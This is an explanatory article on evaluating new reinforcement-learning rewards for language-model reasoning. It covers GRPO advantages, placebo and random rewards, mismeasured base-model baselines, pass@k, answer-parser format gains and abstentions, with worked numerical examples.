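# How to Test Whether a New Reward for Language-Model Reasoning Measures Reasoning

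## What a claim about a new reward says

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rating each of its attempts with a number, called the reward signal, and changing the system so that highly rated attempts become more likely. Developers now rely on it to improve how language models handle mathematics, programming and other problems that take several steps. A base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. From its earlier training on text, it already gives some probability to right answers, wrong answers, layouts and styles of working. These probabilities are its pretrained prior. Reinforcement learning shifts them, and the reward signal is meant to set the direction.

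In the most common version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer against a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such programs, attributes RLVR's appeal to its low cost, since nobody has to annotate anything. But RLVR still needs an answer key or tests, and neither exists for much of what people want from language models, so researchers keep proposing other rewards. The usual evidence for a proposal is a higher benchmark score after training. That evidence is weaker than it appears, because some models improve even under rewards that carry no information.

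### From a question to an update

Much of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the training program samples a group of complete answers from the model, including the reasoning. Each answer is called a rollout, and the rollouts differ because sampling is random. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, but groups of 8 or 16 are now common. A reward function then assigns each rollout a number. The standard choice is the ground-truth reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

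GRPO next compares each rollout with its group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, n is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on group size and on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root gives about +1.62 and −0.54.

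In the update, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower it for the rest. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the adjustment. A reward for the final answer gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a pointless digression in a correct solution gets the same advantage as the decisive step. The algorithm adds up these adjustments over many questions before it changes the parameters. Most versions also restrain the change, for instance by clipping, which limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in one update. The updated model then produces new rollouts and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of rounds.

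If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Doubling all the rewards, or adding ten to each, doesn't change the advantages, because only relative differences within the group count. Rarer outcomes get more weight. If seven rollouts are right and one is wrong, the failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each success has only +0.38. The formula has no term for correctness, and Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes. A researcher can replace the checker with any function that returns a number, and the rest of the algorithm will run as before.

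### Kinds of new reward

Most proposals fall into one of five kinds.

- **Majority vote.** The program treats the most frequent final answer among the model's own rollouts as the key, then gives 1 to every rollout that matches it and 0 to the others, as in *TTRL* (2025).
- **The model's own confidence.** *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses only a measure of how certain the model is of the text it produces.
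- **Likelihood of a reference answer.** The program puts the known answer after the model's reasoning and takes as reward the probability that the model gives it there, as in *RLPR* (2025), or the logarithm of that probability, the variant that *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found most dependable.
- **A judge model's score.** A second language model grades the rollout, for example against a list of criteria written for that question, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, arranged for medicine and science.
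- **Step-by-step scores.** A process reward model rates each intermediate step, which gives the learner more to go on but, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, may reward steps that look plausible over steps that are valid.

Every kind of reward relies on an assumed link between something a computer can calculate and something the designer cares about. A designer who uses majority vote, for example, assumes that answers many rollouts agree on tend to be correct.

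Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that a higher score is weak evidence of such a link. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Training with the ground-truth reward raised it by 29.1 points.

### Four claims in one sentence

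"Our reward improves reasoning" can mean that the score rose, that it rose because of the information in the reward, that this information tracks sound reasoning, or that the model can now solve problems it could not solve before. Researchers often use one benchmark table to support all four claims.

The most modest claim is that the score rose, and even this requires a fair measurement of the base model. The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the test problems. The base and trained models both need suitable prompts, the same method of extracting answers, the same length limits, and enough runs to rule out luck. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most of them reported base-model scores well below official or standardised measurements. In quite a few cases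 the trained model did worse than the properly measured base model, so even the claim that the score rose was wrong.

Even if the rise is real, comparing the model before and after training cannot show that the reward's information caused it. The model has also spent hundreds of updates on mathematics questions, in a particular prompt format, under an algorithm with its own biases, and these could have caused the rise instead. To isolate the effect of the information, a researcher needs another training run that is identical except for its reward. That run uses a placebo reward, which resembles the new reward but lacks the information the new reward is said to carry. The simplest placebo is a random reward.

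A reward can beat its placebo and still measure the wrong thing, such as tidy formatting or a confident tone. Even the ground-truth reward measures only final answers, so a lucky guess earns as much as a proof. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a checker makes an error when it accepts a correct answer reached through flawed steps. On five benchmarks that combine images and text, *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that RLVR raised answer accuracy, but the share of answers both correct and consistent with their own reasoning did not change. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained models to give the answer directly, without reasoning. This brought gains similar to those from training with written reasoning on tasks where that reasoning had scored low for both causal importance and verifiability, with final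 accuracies about 0.05 apart on average. The gap was 0.18 on tasks where the reasoning scored high on either measure. Accuracy can evidently improve without the written reasoning causing the improvement. To support a claim about reasoning, a researcher has to test whether the reward scores sound solutions above unsound ones when both end in the same answer.

The most ambitious claim, new ability, calls for a different yardstick. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will usually fail it at pass@1, yet the solution is within its reach. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

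pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.01 per attempt, its pass@1 is 1% but its pass@256 is about 92%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare base models with their RLVR-trained versions. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k on every benchmark, in one case by about 9 points at k = 128. Because more attempts also give a model more chances to guess the answer, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model had answered 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. They concluded that training had made the model find its existing solutions more reliably but had added no new ones.

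Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the inference. In their runs, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable, so the average fell despite the gains. When they restricted updates to problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A falling average therefore doesn't rule out new ability, but a few newly solved problems don't prove it either. If the base model has a 0.001 probability of solving a problem on each attempt, there is a 77% chance that it will fail all 256 attempts, and it may solve the problem in the next batch without any training. To show new ability, researchers need to find newly solved problems that the base model still fails in an equal number of fresh attempts, and to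 read the solutions.

A similar caution applies to an experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026). On a single competition problem, a reward that gave partial credit for intermediate steps raised a model's success rate from about 4% to 92%, compared with only 10% for a plain right-or-wrong reward. This is strong evidence that a richer reward can teach a model what a sparse one cannot. But a base model that succeeds 4% of the time would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so by the pass@k standard the richer reward made the model more reliable.

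The claims do not each depend on the one before. A reward might rank solutions perfectly and still not raise any score if the model never produces a good solution to reward.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

Simple bookkeeping keeps the claims apart:

measured gain = correction of a badly measured baseline + effect of training under a placebo reward + reward-specific gain

The reward-specific gain is the improvement under the new reward minus the improvement under a matched placebo. In an invented example, a research team reports that its new reward raised a model's score from 48% to 74%, a gain of 26 points. Someone else measures the base model again with a suitable prompt and gets 57%, then trains it with a placebo reward and gets 68%.

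| Model (all scores invented) | Score | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, as reported | 48% | |
| Base model, measured fairly | 57% | 9 points: baseline correction |
| After training with the placebo reward | 68% | 11 points: placebo effect |
| After training with the new reward | 74% | 6 points: reward-specific gain |

Of the 26 points, 6 depend on what distinguishes the new reward from its placebo. The sum is 26 whatever the two middle scores are, because each is added once and subtracted once. The breakdown is therefore informative only if those two scores were measured carefully.

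The reward-specific gain does not depend on the baseline. It is 74 − 68 = 6 points whether the base model's score should be 48% or 57%, provided that both trained models are evaluated on the same test under the same conditions. In the result from Shao and colleagues, the ground-truth reward's gain over the random one is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points. Even a reward that is informative by construction has only a small advantage on this model and benchmark, so a small reward-specific gain does not by itself show that a new reward is bad. Six points would be a good result where the ground-truth reward achieves 7.7 and a poor one where it achieves 30, which is why a study needs the ground-truth reward as a positive control.

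The placebo effect can also be negative. Shao and colleagues found that several models outside the Qwen family stayed flat or got worse under uninformative rewards. Suppose a model scores 40% before training, 36% after training with the placebo, and 45% after training with the new reward. The improvement over the base model is 5 points, but the reward-specific gain is 9, so leaving out the placebo would understate the reward's effect.

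The placebo effect also varies between setups, so researchers can't look up a standard value. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to continue training a partly trained version of the open model OLMo-2 on "questions" made of random tokens. The model initially scored 20.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%, but when the prompt contained only random tokens, no measurement exceeded 23%. The best of 32 runs overstates the typical result, but the gap is large enough to show that a prompt's wording can determine whether a placebo works. A placebo run therefore has to use the same model, questions, prompt and length of training as the run it controls for.

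The choice of placebo matters as much. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) added an extra signal to an AI agent's training, an exercise in predicting a target text. The agent reached 69.3% with the true targets, 61.5% with bare unrelated words and 76.0% with the true targets shuffled. Subtracting each placebo's score gives the true targets a gain of 7.8 points over the unrelated words but a loss of 6.7 points against the shuffled targets. The sizes of the parts also depended on how they were measured and did not add up cleanly, although their order stayed the same. A reward-specific gain is therefore always relative to a specific placebo, and the most informative placebo keeps everything about the new signal except the information being tested.

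### A valid reward amplifies too

GRPO trains on rollouts that the model produced, so even a good reward strengthens habits the model already has. The common criticism that a new reward merely amplified what the model could already do is therefore incomplete. If a model sometimes checks its answer by substituting it back into the equation, and is right more often when it does, the ground-truth reward will make checking more common, which is the kind of amplification the designer wanted.

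The reward itself has to favour the good habit. In the group of eight above, suppose that three rollouts include such a check and that both correct ones are among them. The average advantage of the three is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3 ≈ +0.96, against −0.58 for the five without a check, so the reward favours checking. A random reward is equally likely for rollouts with and without a check, so over many groups the average advantage of each kind is zero. If checking still becomes more common under a random reward, the cause must be chance or the training algorithm.

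Majority vote is a harder case. Suppose that five of eight rollouts answer 12, three answer 15, and the truth is 15. The vote gives each wrong rollout an advantage of +0.77 and each right one −1.29, so on this question it reinforces the wrong answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all rewards computed from the model's own outputs sharpen its initial preferences, which helps where confidence correlates with correctness and fails badly where it does not. In their experiments, scores under such rewards rose and later fell.

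*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) examined whole updates instead of single questions and found more information in the vote than this suggests. On five models, the expected update under majority vote pointed in the same direction as the expected update under the ground-truth reward, to within measurement error. In one training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them. The errors differ from question to question, so they largely cancel when the algorithm adds them up, while the correct votes reinforce each other. The two findings are compatible because one concerns single updates and the other a long run, and Wilson and colleagues also found that the model trained on true answers performed better in the end. They expect majority vote to fail when many questions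 share the same mistake, as with a common misconception, because those errors no longer cancel.

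## Measuring what the model could do before training

If the base model is measured badly, training can raise its score without improving its answers. Suppose a model solves 60% of the test problems, but the scoring program can read only 80% of its answers. If right and wrong answers are equally hard to read, the model scores 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%. Training then teaches it to put its answers where the program can read 98% of them. The score rises to 0.60 × 0.98 ≈ 59%, although the model solves no more problems than before.

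Testing both models under identical conditions doesn't prevent this. Researchers often train with the same prompt, length limit and answer-reading program that they test with, so the trained model has had hundreds of updates to adapt to them, while the base model has had none.

### How a test can underrate the base model

One common mistake is using the wrong chat template, the markers that show a conversational model where each turn begins and ends. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) compared three prompt formats and found that models trained to follow instructions lost accuracy without their template. They note that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no template at all, so a format that suits one model can lower another's accuracy.

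A base model has mostly learned to continue text. Without a few worked examples in the prompt to show the expected format, it may solve a problem but state the answer in a form that a strict parser, the program that extracts the final answer, does not recognise.

Temperature sets how random the sampling is. At zero the model always produces its most likely next token, and higher values make less likely tokens more probable. Across nine models, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 could change accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points. Comparing the base and trained models at the same temperature may still be unfair. Yue and colleagues observed that their base model deteriorated at temperatures above 1, while the trained model stayed fairly stable.

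The limit on answer length matters because answers it cuts off usually count as wrong. When Hochlehnert and colleagues lowered the limit for three models, accuracy fell by amounts that depended on the model and the test.

### Seven papers and their baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, a paper on training with a single example, and three on rewarding a model's own confidence. Without rerunning the models, they compared each paper's reported score for the untrained model with the score from the developer's official release or the standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Where a paper described its settings, they also tried to guess what had gone wrong.

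The discrepancies are large. On MATH-500, Shao and colleagues reported a baseline of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures are 36.2% and 51.7%, respectively. The gap is widest for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, with 41.6% versus 64.6%.

With the higher baseline, the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B look quite different:

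| Reward used by Shao and colleagues | Score after training | Gain over their baseline (49.4%) | Difference from the standardised baseline (64.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Selected wrong answers | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

The model trained on format alone ends slightly below the standardised score of the untrained model. A summary of the essay by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains*, lists two more such cases. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, the base model had trouble with the answer format used for a set of grade-school problems, but it outscored the trained model when the more usual format was used. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the trained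 model did not beat the base model's official score, which came from a prompt with worked examples. Other gains are smaller than reported but do not disappear. The single-example paper reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the gain is still about 22 points against a baseline of 51.7%.

The two scores in the last column of the table come from different test setups. A setup that adds 15 points to the base model's score might also raise the trained model's score. Only testing both models under the same conditions can show whether it does, which is one reason Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and individual outputs. Their comparison shows that the reported gains are poorly supported, but not how large the true gains are.

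Hochlehnert and colleagues provide some evidence of how large the true gains might be. They tested three other versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, using the same framework as for the base model. These versions scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, a gain of 12 to 15 points, which is about half of the 29.1 points that Shao and colleagues reported for the ground-truth reward. Shao and colleagues' own trained model scored 78.5%, in the same range, so the unsuitable setup seems to have hurt mainly the base model.

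A second objection is that the base model had worked examples in its prompt and the trained model did not. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, but answer that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding examples to a prompt, which requires no training. That is a reasonable standard for recommending the training, but the comparison is weaker evidence of what the training did to the model. Measuring that effect requires testing both models with and without examples.

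In a blog post about Spurious Rewards, Shao and colleagues acknowledged that sensitivity to prompts leads different papers to report different baselines, which makes absolute scores hard to compare. They said their findings held across several prompts. Their main comparison is between rewards, and a wrong baseline shifts all of those gains equally. They have also made the paper's abstract more cautious. In June 2025, they suggested there that training must be bringing out useful reasoning from pretraining. In the February 2026 version, they warn that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

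### A better score from a meaningless prompt

The same blog post shows how much a prompt can affect accuracy. The Spurious Rewards team gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a prompt of lorem ipsum placeholder text with the question inserted, and the model scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 than it did with Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder text also did better than the prompts that two other research groups, including Hochlehnert and colleagues, had used.

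Adding this gain to the reported baseline of 49.4% gives about 69%, close to the 70.8% the model reached after 300 training steps with random rewards. The filler contains no mathematics and changes none of the model's parameters, so the model must already have been able to solve those extra problems. A score under the default prompt can therefore be far below what the model is able to do.

No single prompt fixes this for every model. When Shao and colleagues forced models to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, but accuracy fell from 41.6% to 22.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36.8% to 8.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write code in its solutions and was more accurate when it did.

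A sensible procedure is to try the same prompts on the base and trained models using separate practice problems, then run each model on the test with the prompt that worked best for it. Choosing prompts on the test itself would favour whichever model happened to get a lucky prompt, and searching hundreds of prompts for the base model alone would be as unfair as not searching at all. The spread across prompts is also worth reporting. If the base model ranges from 49% to 69% and the trained model stays near 70%, training has made the model less dependent on its prompt, which is useful but isn't evidence of better reasoning.

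### Gains in answer format

After training a model on mathematics, researchers often test it in other subjects and take a higher score as a sign that its reasoning has improved in general. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of such a gain comes from where the model writes its answer. Many parsers look for a LaTeX command that draws a box around the final answer. On one science question, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a parser that reads only boxes would mark the base model wrong.

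Lyu's method needs no training. It scores the stored outputs of a base model and its trained successor twice, once with a box-only parser copied from public code and once with a fixed parser that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text. The format gain is the difference between the gains measured with the two parsers. On 500 questions from the science test ARC-Challenge, the gain was 30.6 points with the box-only parser and 9.8 with the fixed parser, so the format gain was 20.8 points, or 68% of the box-only gain.

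Lyu applied this to released pairs of models, using ARC-Challenge and two broad multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Four pairs, all with about 7 billion parameters, showed a clear gain that the fixed parser could also measure. The gain averaged 22.5 points with the public parsers and 4.0 with the fixed parser, so 82% of the gain measured by the public parsers came from format. The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. To check the fixed parser, Lyu had language models read a sample of the responses without seeing the answer key, which gave a share of 77%.

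These percentages depend heavily on the setup. On the same ARC-Challenge outputs, the gain was only 1.0 point with a parser that also picks up letters from the text, and there was a loss of 1.8 points with one that looks for a line beginning "Answer:". A different prompt in a pilot lowered the format share of one pair on MMLU from over 85% to 31%. For the one larger pair that had gains to split, with 32 billion parameters, the share was about 2%, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Lyu also generated new outputs with new prompts, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published score.

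The result also does not extend to mathematics. On MATH-500 and the grade-school test GSM8K, at least 96% of the readable answers were in a box for both base and trained models, and the box-only parsers showed almost no format gain. The result mainly weakens the claim that training on mathematics made a model better at other subjects.

### Unequal budgets and missing abstentions

A trained model can also look better than its base model because it gets more attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring pattern in which papers report pass@k with a large k for the trained model but allow the base model only one or five attempts. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@8 of 94%, so comparing these two numbers would show a 64-point gain for a model that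 had not changed.

Similar labels can make the mismatch hard to notice. Suppose eight sampled answers to a problem are 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 7, 9 and 20, and the correct answer is 15.

| Measure | What it reports | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| avg@8 | Average accuracy of the eight answers, an estimate of pass@1 | 25% |
| maj@8 | Accuracy of the most common answer | 0% |
| pass@8 | Whether any of the eight is correct | 100% |

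Tu and colleagues re-evaluated released models with a common prompt and parser and 32 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one trained model called Open-RS3 scored 30.9% instead of the reported 46.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant difference between this model and the one it was trained from. But on problems from another competition, a different model scored 85.7% in the standardised evaluation, higher than the reported 79.3%. Tu and colleagues treat these gaps as evidence that scores depend on the evaluation, since some of the original figures used different measures.

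A model's score also depends on how many questions it declines to answer. Most rewards give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess can only help. In a hypothetical example, a base model attempts 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 200 right, for a score of 20%. After training, it gives the same 200 right answers but also attempts the other 500 questions and gets 50 right. Its score rises to 25%, but it now gives 450 more wrong answers.

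Tu and colleagues found a pattern of this kind on factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left only 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Reinforcement learning probably wasn't the main reason for the drop in unanswered questions, because a comparable model trained only on written examples of reasoning left just 76. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and its successor DeepSeek-R1 left 81, but accuracy on the questions both attempted also rose, from 27.5% to 34.6%. Counting abstentions separately helps distinguish a model that is more accurate from one that only attempts more questions.

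### What the base model can do with more attempts

The trained model should also be compared with a majority vote, which means sampling the base model several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose that the base model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 40%, but a vote over 64 samples will almost always be right. If training raises pass@1 on such problems to nearly 100%, the model needs less computation each time someone uses it, but voting could already have found those answers from the base model's samples. This comparison is especially relevant for a majority-vote reward, because the vote is the only training signal.

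A fair comparison gives both models the same compute budget. Researchers usually draw the same number of samples from each model, but trained models may write longer answers. If the trained model uses 2,000 tokens per answer and the base model uses 1,000, then 16 samples from the trained model use as many tokens as 32 from the base model. Training also takes compute, although this is spread over every later use of the model.

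Majority vote shows what a user could obtain without an answer key. Pass@k needs the key, because something has to recognise the one correct answer among k. Estimating it from exactly k samples per problem gives noisy results, so Yue and colleagues follow a method that Mark Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021 for models that write code. It draws n samples for each problem, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

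pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k samples that contain no correct answer. With n = 8 samples, c = 2 correct and k = 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 possible selections, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79. Inserting the observed success rate of 2/8 into the formula for independent attempts would give 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68, and estimates of that kind are too low on average. The formula with selections is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

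The precision of the pass@k estimate depends on k. When k equals n, the number of samples drawn per problem, there is only one possible selection, so each problem scores either 0 or 1, and a single lucky sample can decide which. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each of their curves, so the curves are noisiest at their right-hand ends, where base models overtake trained ones.

### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

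Yue and colleagues gave base and trained models the same prompt, with no worked examples, and the same limit of 16,384 tokens. This produced some very low baselines. They measured a pass@1 of 34.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%, so the pass@1 gains Yue and colleagues report are probably too large. The low baselines don't weaken their conclusion about large k in the same way, because the base model caught up with the trained model even though the prompt put it at a disadvantage.

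They supported the conclusion with several other tests:

- With repeated sampling on the 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19, all of which were among those 23.
- On programming problems, where a guess will hardly ever pass every test, the curves crossed in much the same way. In a listed range of these problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not.
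- For two AIME problems, the base model assigned high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote. This suggests that it could have produced them itself, although two problems are a small sample.
- A model that had learned from the written solutions of a stronger model stayed above the base model along the whole curve. The measure can therefore detect an expansion of ability when there is one.

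Lucky guesses are a risk on AIME because answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a model guessed at random 1,024 times, it would hit the right answer at least once about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and the curves were still similar. As with the grade-school problems, they read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

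The crossing is less uniform than the summary of their paper suggests. When they compared six training algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, all six trained models still scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On new problems from a harder collection, three of the six were slightly ahead of the base model. The clearest decline was in a longer run, where pass@256 on those new problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9% between steps 150 and 450, while pass@1 rose from 25.1% to 28.3%.

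Later work supports both sides. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, agree that RLVR mainly concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss at k = 5 or k = 10, but those values are far below the point where Yue's curves usually cross. Their results also hint at the same effect. On the 2024 AIME problems, DeepScaleR's lead over the model it was trained from shrank from 9.0 points at k = 1 to 0.2 at k = 10, while the lead of a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning grew from 5.7 to 13.5.

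Others have changed the training itself. According to the review by Tu and colleagues, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained for longer, with periodic resets and limits on how far the model could drift, and reported solutions that sampling from the base model did not reach. Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck found that GRPO tends to reinforce answers that are already likely. They added a bonus for unlikely correct answers, which improved theorem-proving results over many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, a planned order of training problems. Wen and colleagues instead changed the measure, counting an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are valid. Tu and colleagues note that this often shows larger gains from training.

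Most of these replies are compatible with the original finding. Yue and colleagues studied common training methods and themselves called for better exploration and longer training. The evidence suggests that standard RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, and that other methods can sometimes help it find new ones.

Crossing curves do not by themselves show that a new reward is uninformative, since the curves also crossed for Yue's trained models, which learned from correct answers. Consider a test with two problems. The base model solves one with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other with probability 0.02, and the trained model solves them with probabilities 0.95 and 0. Training has raised pass@1 from 26% to 47.5% and lowered pass@256 from almost 100% to 50%. Even a perfect reward could produce this result, because a group of eight rollouts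 on the harder problem has an 85% chance of containing no correct answer. The reward therefore rarely has a success to reinforce, and updates from other problems can eliminate the rare solution.

Even if the trained model's pass@k curve stays above the base model's at every k, that doesn't validate the reward, because the comparison only covers the model before and after training. If training with a placebo reward gives the same curve, the information in the new reward made no measurable difference, whether or not the curve crosses the base model's.

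### What to report about the baseline

A study of a new reward should report the following for the base model and for every trained model:

- **Prompts.** Scores under the same list of prompts, with and without worked examples, together with any official or standardised score for the base model and an explanation of large differences.
- **Generation settings.** The chat template, temperature and token limit, and the share of answers that the limit cut off.
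- **Answer reading.** The name of the parser, the share of outputs in which it found an answer, and the scores from a second parser that accepts other ways of stating an answer, as Lyu recommends. The share for the base model is available before any training begins.
- **Attempts.** Pass@1, majority-vote accuracy and a full pass@k curve with the same values of k for each model, plus the average number of tokens per answer. The number of samples should be well above the largest k that matters to the argument.
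- **Abstentions.** The number of unanswered questions and the accuracy on questions that both models attempted, which Tu and colleagues include in their minimum standard.
- **Repetition and test data.** The variation between repeated evaluations, and results on at least one test whose problems the base model has not memorised.
- **Raw material.** The individual outputs and the trained models, so that others can score the same answers again.

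## Placebo rewards and what each one removes

A placebo run shows how much of a model's improvement depended on the reward's information, but a reward usually carries several kinds of information. A judge model's score, for example, may reflect whether an answer is right, whether it follows the requested layout, how long it is and how hard the question was. Each placebo removes only some of these, so the choice of placebo determines which explanations the experiment can test.

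### Constant and random rewards

A constant placebo gives every rollout the same reward. Each reward then equals the group's mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantage to zero in this case, so the reward produces no update. The placebo therefore removes both the information in the reward and the training it drives. If the score still rises, the cause must be something other than the reward, such as an extra term in the training objective.

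A random reward gives each rollout 1 with a fixed probability, γ, and 0 otherwise, regardless of the question or the answer. Most groups then contain both values, so training still changes the model. The questions, the prompt, the model's own rollouts and the algorithm stay the same. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, and if most of the rewarded rollouts are correct, so are most of the penalised ones. Shao and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that a random reward helps a good model because most of the rollouts it happens to reward are correct. The remaining explanations for any improvement are chance and the biases of the algorithm itself.

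The value of γ also matters because it changes how often updates occur and how balanced they are, even though the rewards are equally uninformative at both settings below. In groups of eight, γ = 0.5 produces mixed rewards in 99% of groups, usually with a fairly even split, while γ = 0.001 does so in only 0.8%. In nearly all of those rare groups, one randomly rewarded rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38.

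### Format-only rewards

A format-only reward gives 1 to every rollout with the requested layout, whether or not its answer is correct. Shao and colleagues, for example, rewarded any response that contained at least one non-empty answer box.

The format-only placebo rewards any boxed answer without checking whether it is correct. It still favours finishing, because a rollout that gets stuck repeating itself or reaches the length limit before answering has no box. Finished answers are more likely to be right than unfinished ones. Any reward that scores a final answer must first find it, so it includes a format reward. The placebo measures the effect of that part alone.

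A reward for boxing the answer can stop affecting training. If six of a question's eight rollouts have a box, those six each have an advantage of +0.58 and the other two each have −1.73. Once all eight have a box, every advantage is zero and the question stops contributing to training.

### Wrong labels still carry information

Rewarding wrong answers removes less than rewarding at random. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used two versions. One, the inverted reward, gives 1 to every incorrect rollout and 0 to every correct one. It contains exactly as much information as the ground-truth reward, since swapping the zeros and ones recovers the original. In a group with two correct rollouts out of eight, the correct ones have an advantage of −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58. These are the values from normal training with their signs reversed, so this reward tests whether the direction of the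 signal matters.

The other version, which Shao and colleagues also used, rewards a rollout only if it matches one particular wrong answer. They took a majority vote on each training question, kept only the questions where the vote was wrong, and rewarded rollouts that agreed with it. If the correct answer is 15 and the majority answer is 12, a rollout that answers 12 receives 1, and one that answers 15 or 7 receives 0.

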